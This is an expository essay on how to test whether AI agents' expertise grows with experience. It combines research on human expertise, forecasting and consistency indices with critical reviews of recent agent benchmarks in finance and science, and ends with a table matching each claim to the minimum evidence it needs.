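There is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes rare successes more common, which can be very valuable when users want a correct answer on the first attempt. It remains open whether prolonged training also lets a model solve problems that were effectively beyond it, and Zhang and colleagues still described the question as debated in October 2026. A model that fails 1,408 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.2%, so a convincing test needs thousands of attempts per problem. It also needs repeated measurements of the untrained model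 and answers that are hard to guess.

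## What would show that expertise has grown

A gain that survives those controls is real, but it is still a gain on a particular test. An agent has expertise only if it does the work of a field well, even on cases nobody has written a test for, and continues to do so. Psychologists have long studied how to check for expertise in people, whose experience and confidence are easy to mistake for skill. Their studies didn't involve language models, so we can only infer that the results apply to agents, and that inference is safer for some results than for others.

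### How researchers recognise expertise in people

In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson describes expert performance as superior performance that a person can reproduce on tasks representative of the field. For example, chess masters almost always beat recreational players, and medical specialists diagnose diseases correctly far more often than advanced students do. This standard carries over easily to agents because it depends only on what the performer does.

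Reputation is weaker evidence of expertise. Ericsson reports that people whose peers regard them as experts sometimes do no better than novices at picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients or making forecasts. Long experience can also change people without making them more skilled. Doctors' handwriting, for instance, is less legible than that of other health professionals.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, summarise the findings: livestock judges, test pilots, chess players and accountants did well, while experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less reliable on signs of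 fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule, so a gain on one part of a job is weak evidence of a gain on the other parts.

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein studied skilled firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to contain reliable cues, and the person needs enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. Poker meets both conditions even though its cues are uncertain, because good players make better bets despite losing many hands.

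Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, and the predictions came true because this spread the disease.

These two conditions probably apply to agents too, because no learner can find a reliable rule in outcomes that don't follow one. The amount of practice people need is a poor guide to how much an agent needs, since a language model has already read much of a field's literature before it works on its first case.

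Political and economic forecasting does not meet the conditions. In Philip Tetlock's long study of it, the forecasts of some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field distinguished the better forecasters, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The better ones drew on many ideas, doubted grand theories and changed their minds more readily.

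In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Saying 90% for such events gives an average of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Saying 50% every time gives the same score, so the experts' overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew about those events. Saying 70% would have given 0.21. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments suggested that it is possible to find and train good forecasters.

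### Measuring consistency when there is no answer key

No later event shows whether a film review was right or a prison sentence fair. For such fields, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) that needs no correct answers. It assumes that an expert responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again. The index is

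discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases.

For k cases, each scored r times, let x_ij be the j-th score for case i, x̄_i the average for that case and x̄ the overall average. The usual measures are

discrimination = r Σ(x̄_i − x̄)² / (k − 1),

inconsistency = ΣΣ(x_ij − x̄_i)² / [k(r − 1)].

Suppose an agent rates the risk of three loan applications twice each, on a scale from 1 to 10. It gives the first application 1 and 3, the second 4 and 6, and the third 7 and 9. The averages are 2, 5 and 8, so discrimination is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 18. Inconsistency is 6/3 = 2, and the index, discrimination divided by inconsistency, is 9. Another agent gives 3 and 5, 4 and 6, and 5 and 7. Its inconsistency is also 2, but it barely tells the applications apart, so its discrimination is only 2 and its index is 1.

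Suppose a third agent gives 7 and 9, 4 and 6, and 1 and 3. Its index is 9, the same as the first agent's, although it rates the applications in the opposite order. At least one of these two agents is badly wrong, and the index can't show which. An agent that scored applications only by length would also discriminate between them with perfect consistency.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, therefore describe a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They compared the index with accuracy on two tasks that have correct answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted from nine places. The rank correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting, so the index gives some information about accuracy but can't replace measuring it. Closeness to the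 group's average answer tracked accuracy well in both tasks, though people can also agree on a poor answer.

The index may be most useful for following one learner over time. Weiss and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which trainees' scores on the index kept rising long after their number of accidents had stopped falling. Consistency is also useful in itself. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician, because it applied the same weights every time.

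An agent can too easily get a high index by looking up its first answer or by using settings that make its output repeat. A fair test would clear the agent's memory of the first attempt and change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, wording and document order.

### What each kind of evidence excludes

Testing an agent on new cases from the same field rules out the use of stored answers only if those cases differ in substance from the ones it has seen. An agent that has analyzed a healthy company needs different reasoning for one whose profits rise while its cash runs out, but it could reuse its earlier answer if the same company appeared under a new name.

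A retention test gives the agent a long run of unrelated tasks, then freezes its memory and tests it again on the original kind of work. This excludes gains that depend on a recent example and gains that are lost when later notes overwrite earlier ones, as happened to several of the agents that managed their own memory. Transfer tests go further by checking whether, for example, practice on company accounts improves work on insurance claims. Human experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, so an agent that fails a transfer test may still be an expert, but only in the narrow area it practiced.

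Blind rating by qualified people guards against the biases of judge models. The raters shouldn't know which version of the agent wrote each answer, and they should use their own professional standards as well as any rubric the agent has trained on. Researchers also need to report how often the raters agree and compare that rate with chance. If two raters each prefer the new version in 80% of pairs, they will agree about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if their choices are independent. Raters who disagree may still be qualified. Ericsson cites a study in which expert auditors' assessments differed from one another more than those of less experienced auditors.

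Raters may still miss a mistake in well-written text, so testers can plant errors, such as a wrong total or a citation that doesn't support its claim. The test set must also include sound documents. An agent that flags nine of ten flawed reports and eight of ten sound ones is flagging most reports whether or not they contain errors. If after practice it flags eight of ten flawed reports and one of ten sound ones, it has become much better at telling them apart, even though it catches one fewer flawed report.

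Scoring forecasts recorded in advance keeps hindsight and persuasive writing from affecting the result. Testers should score the old and new versions of an agent on the same questions and compare both with a simple rule, such as predicting no change, because even experts can do worse than such a rule. Expertise also includes skills that forecast scores don't measure. Tetlock considers political experts very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options.

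The most direct evidence that advice is good is what happens to the people who receive it. Testers can randomly assign clients to the old or new version of the adviser, then compare everyone in each group, including those who ignored the advice. Comparing clients who followed the advice with those who didn't is unreliable, because those who followed it may have been more careful or better funded to begin with. An excellent forecasting record can also mislead, because an adviser whose warnings cause the harm they predict will have one too, as in the typhoid story.

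### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google system in which a group of agents propose, criticise and revise scientific hypotheses. The system compares its hypotheses in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, which rose as it used more computing time on a problem. On their own, these ratings would show only that the system judged its later ideas better than its earlier ones.

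The laboratory results are much stronger evidence. Some existing drugs that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells at concentrations that patients could receive. The system also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In a follow-up paper later that year, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues reported that vorinostat, a cancer drug that acts on one of these targets, reduced fibrosis in laboratory-grown human liver tissue.

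In another test, the system proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The explanation matched a result that José Penadés's laboratory had obtained but not yet published. The match could therefore be judged much like a correct forecast, although the laboratory's earlier papers contained relevant clues.

These experiments show that the system can produce hypotheses worth testing, but not that any of the drugs helps patients. They also don't show how often the system's ideas fail, because scientists chose which ones to pursue. The system improved its hypotheses while working on a problem, but the experiments don't show that its expertise grew, because nobody compared its first attempts at new problems before and after it had gained experience. That comparison would need laboratory tests of proposals from the system at both stages, chosen in the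 same way.

### Financial work over 120 cases

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an agent's expertise grows. It covers 20 kinds of financial work, such as analysing company accounts and calculating insurance payouts, with six cases of each. Cases of the same kind follow the same professional procedure but have different documents and conclusions. Experts and researchers spent about 1,200 hours building the benchmark.

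Four agent systems, all using Qwen3.7-Max, worked through the 120 cases in three shuffled orders. On average, about 16 other tasks came between two cases of the same kind, so the agents had to retain what they learned. After each case, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the report against an expert-written rubric and explained where it had lost marks. The agent could then update its notes. In the control runs, the experimenters reset the agent before every case.

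| Agent system | Score out of 100 with learning | Gain over control | Gain on first three cases of each kind | Gain on last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.5 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
| Codex | 91.2 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 23.6 |
| Letta | 91.7 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| GenericAgent | 83.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 12.4 |

The gains are large, they grow with practice, and all four systems show them on new cases. The main weakness is that the feedback and the final score came from the same rubric, which all six cases of a kind shared. By the fourth case, an agent had seen three of its reports marked under that rubric. Detailed feedback also raised scores by 4 to 8 points more than a complete reference answer did, as one would expect if agents improved partly by learning what the marker rewards. But experts wrote the rubrics from real professional procedures, so learning a rubric also means learning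 something about the job.

Two further results help to separate these possibilities. In every system, report quality, which includes structure and expression, improved more than analysis, use of evidence or conclusions. Giving Claude Code a written expert procedure for each kind of work raised its score from 71.6 to 86.7, a gain of 15 points, compared with 18 from learning. In its best set-up, where it could store only reusable skills, learning raised the score to 93.7. A good written procedure would therefore provide most of the improvement, but a smaller part goes beyond this particular procedure.

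A financial expert also scored the 120 reports from one run. The expert's scores differed from the judge's by 1.6 points on average and never by more than five. But the expert used the same rubric, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the rubric properly, not that professionals would find the reports better. A second expert would have made it possible to measure agreement between people. The benchmark also didn't track any real loans or clients, so it can't show whether the recommendations worked.

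### The same field with unreliable feedback

*FinEvolveBench* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn from predictions whose outcomes become known later. On each of 300 trading days, an agent read recent news and predicted how 31 Chinese industry indices would move relative to the market over the next 10, 20 and 40 trading days. It received each result only after that period ended. The researchers compared five memory methods, including ReasoningBank, with an agent that had no memory.

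Memory didn't reliably help. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all five memory methods did worse on average than no memory, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only one did better, and only slightly. Across both models, memory improved results in 14 of the 60 comparisons. ReasoningBank did better than no memory at 40 days with both models, but this could easily be luck, because 300 days contain only about seven separate 40-day periods.

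In one example, experience misled the agents. In May 2025, the agent without memory correctly predicted that transport shares would lag the market, and they lagged by 10.75 percentage points over 40 trading days. Four of the five agents with memory predicted a rise. Two of those four relied on a lesson they had noted, that shipping recovers when tariffs ease, although they had also noticed falling imports and weaker port activity.

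The results of the two benchmarks fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. Agents improved when procedures recurred and feedback was specific, but not when market movements provided the only feedback. This isn't a controlled test of the theory, because the benchmarks also differed in models, memory methods and kinds of task. It is still a good reason not to assume that an agent that has learned to write better financial reports has become a better judge of the market.

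### Lessons tested on the projects that produced them

Of the three claims of growing expertise, the one Ma and colleagues reported in April 2026 sounds strongest. Their agent turned experience from six projects, such as repairing a faulty research assistant, into background knowledge, warnings, reusable skills and an order for studying the cases. It then averaged 4.0 in all six task categories and succeeded every time. The best alternative method averaged 3.8 in its best category and 1.3 in its worst, which involved planning a system for scientific discovery.

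A new agent that received these lessons also scored 4.0 everywhere. But the lessons came from the same six projects that supplied the tests, so this shows that one agent can use another's notes on a familiar problem, not that either could handle a seventh project. The 15 test samples in each category were five wordings of the request used in three rounds, which is much less varied than 15 different cases.

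Removing any one of the four kinds of material lowered the average score on two diagnostic tasks to between 3.0 and 3.4, so the content of the notes evidently mattered. But the scores depended partly on whether an answer covered particular points, and notes from the same project would naturally list many of them. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings, and they acknowledge that the experiment was small and lacked rigorous significance testing. It also didn't test for expertise that transfers to new work, which remains a reasonable hypothesis.

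### Questions on which experts disagree about values

Some people will object that none of this helps with the questions Dialectica's agents discussed. Economists and Indigenous rights advocates may agree on every fact about a carbon-offset project and still disagree about whether it should go ahead. There is no expert consensus to check answers against, so the choice of raters may determine which answer is judged correct.

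Much of the advice can still be tested, even though the objection is right about the final recommendation. Whether a project reduced emissions, what it cost and whether local people consented are largely factual matters, and testers can plant errors in the briefing papers to see whether the agent notices. They can also test consistency by changing which side benefits. If the agent demands proof of consent from a mining company, it should demand the same from a conservation charity in the same position.

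People on opposing sides can also judge whether the advice is useful to them, by checking whether the agent states their position fairly, identifies the downsides they care about and suggests an option they hadn't considered. Testers should also ask whether the advice helped each side make a decision or find a compromise, because bland advice might offend nobody and still not help. A later version that does better on accuracy, consistency and usefulness to both sides is a better adviser. That wouldn't establish that its values are right, and people who reject its recommendation needn't be making a mistake.

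### Claims and the evidence they need

Each of the first five claims in the table also needs the evidence in the rows above it. The last two extend the claim to a comparison with people or to another field. All the claims need the repeated runs and matched budgets described earlier.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent's answers score higher | The old and new versions answer the same new questions, with the same judge and similar prompts |
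| The agent has learned from experience | It does better with its stored experience than without it on substantially different cases, under criteria that didn't supply its feedback |
| The agent has kept what it learned | The gain remains after a long run of unrelated work, with no further updates |
| The agent has become more expert in this field | Several qualified people prefer its work in blind comparisons and agree more than chance would predict; it catches more planted errors without more false alarms; it treats equivalent cases alike |
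| Its advice leads to better results | Forecasts recorded in advance prove more accurate, where the advice depends on them, and people randomly assigned to the new version have better outcomes |
| It is as good as a human expert | Recognised high performers do the same representative cases with the same information, and blind raters or known outcomes decide |
| Its expertise extends to another field | The new version beats the old one on representative work in that field before it has practised there |
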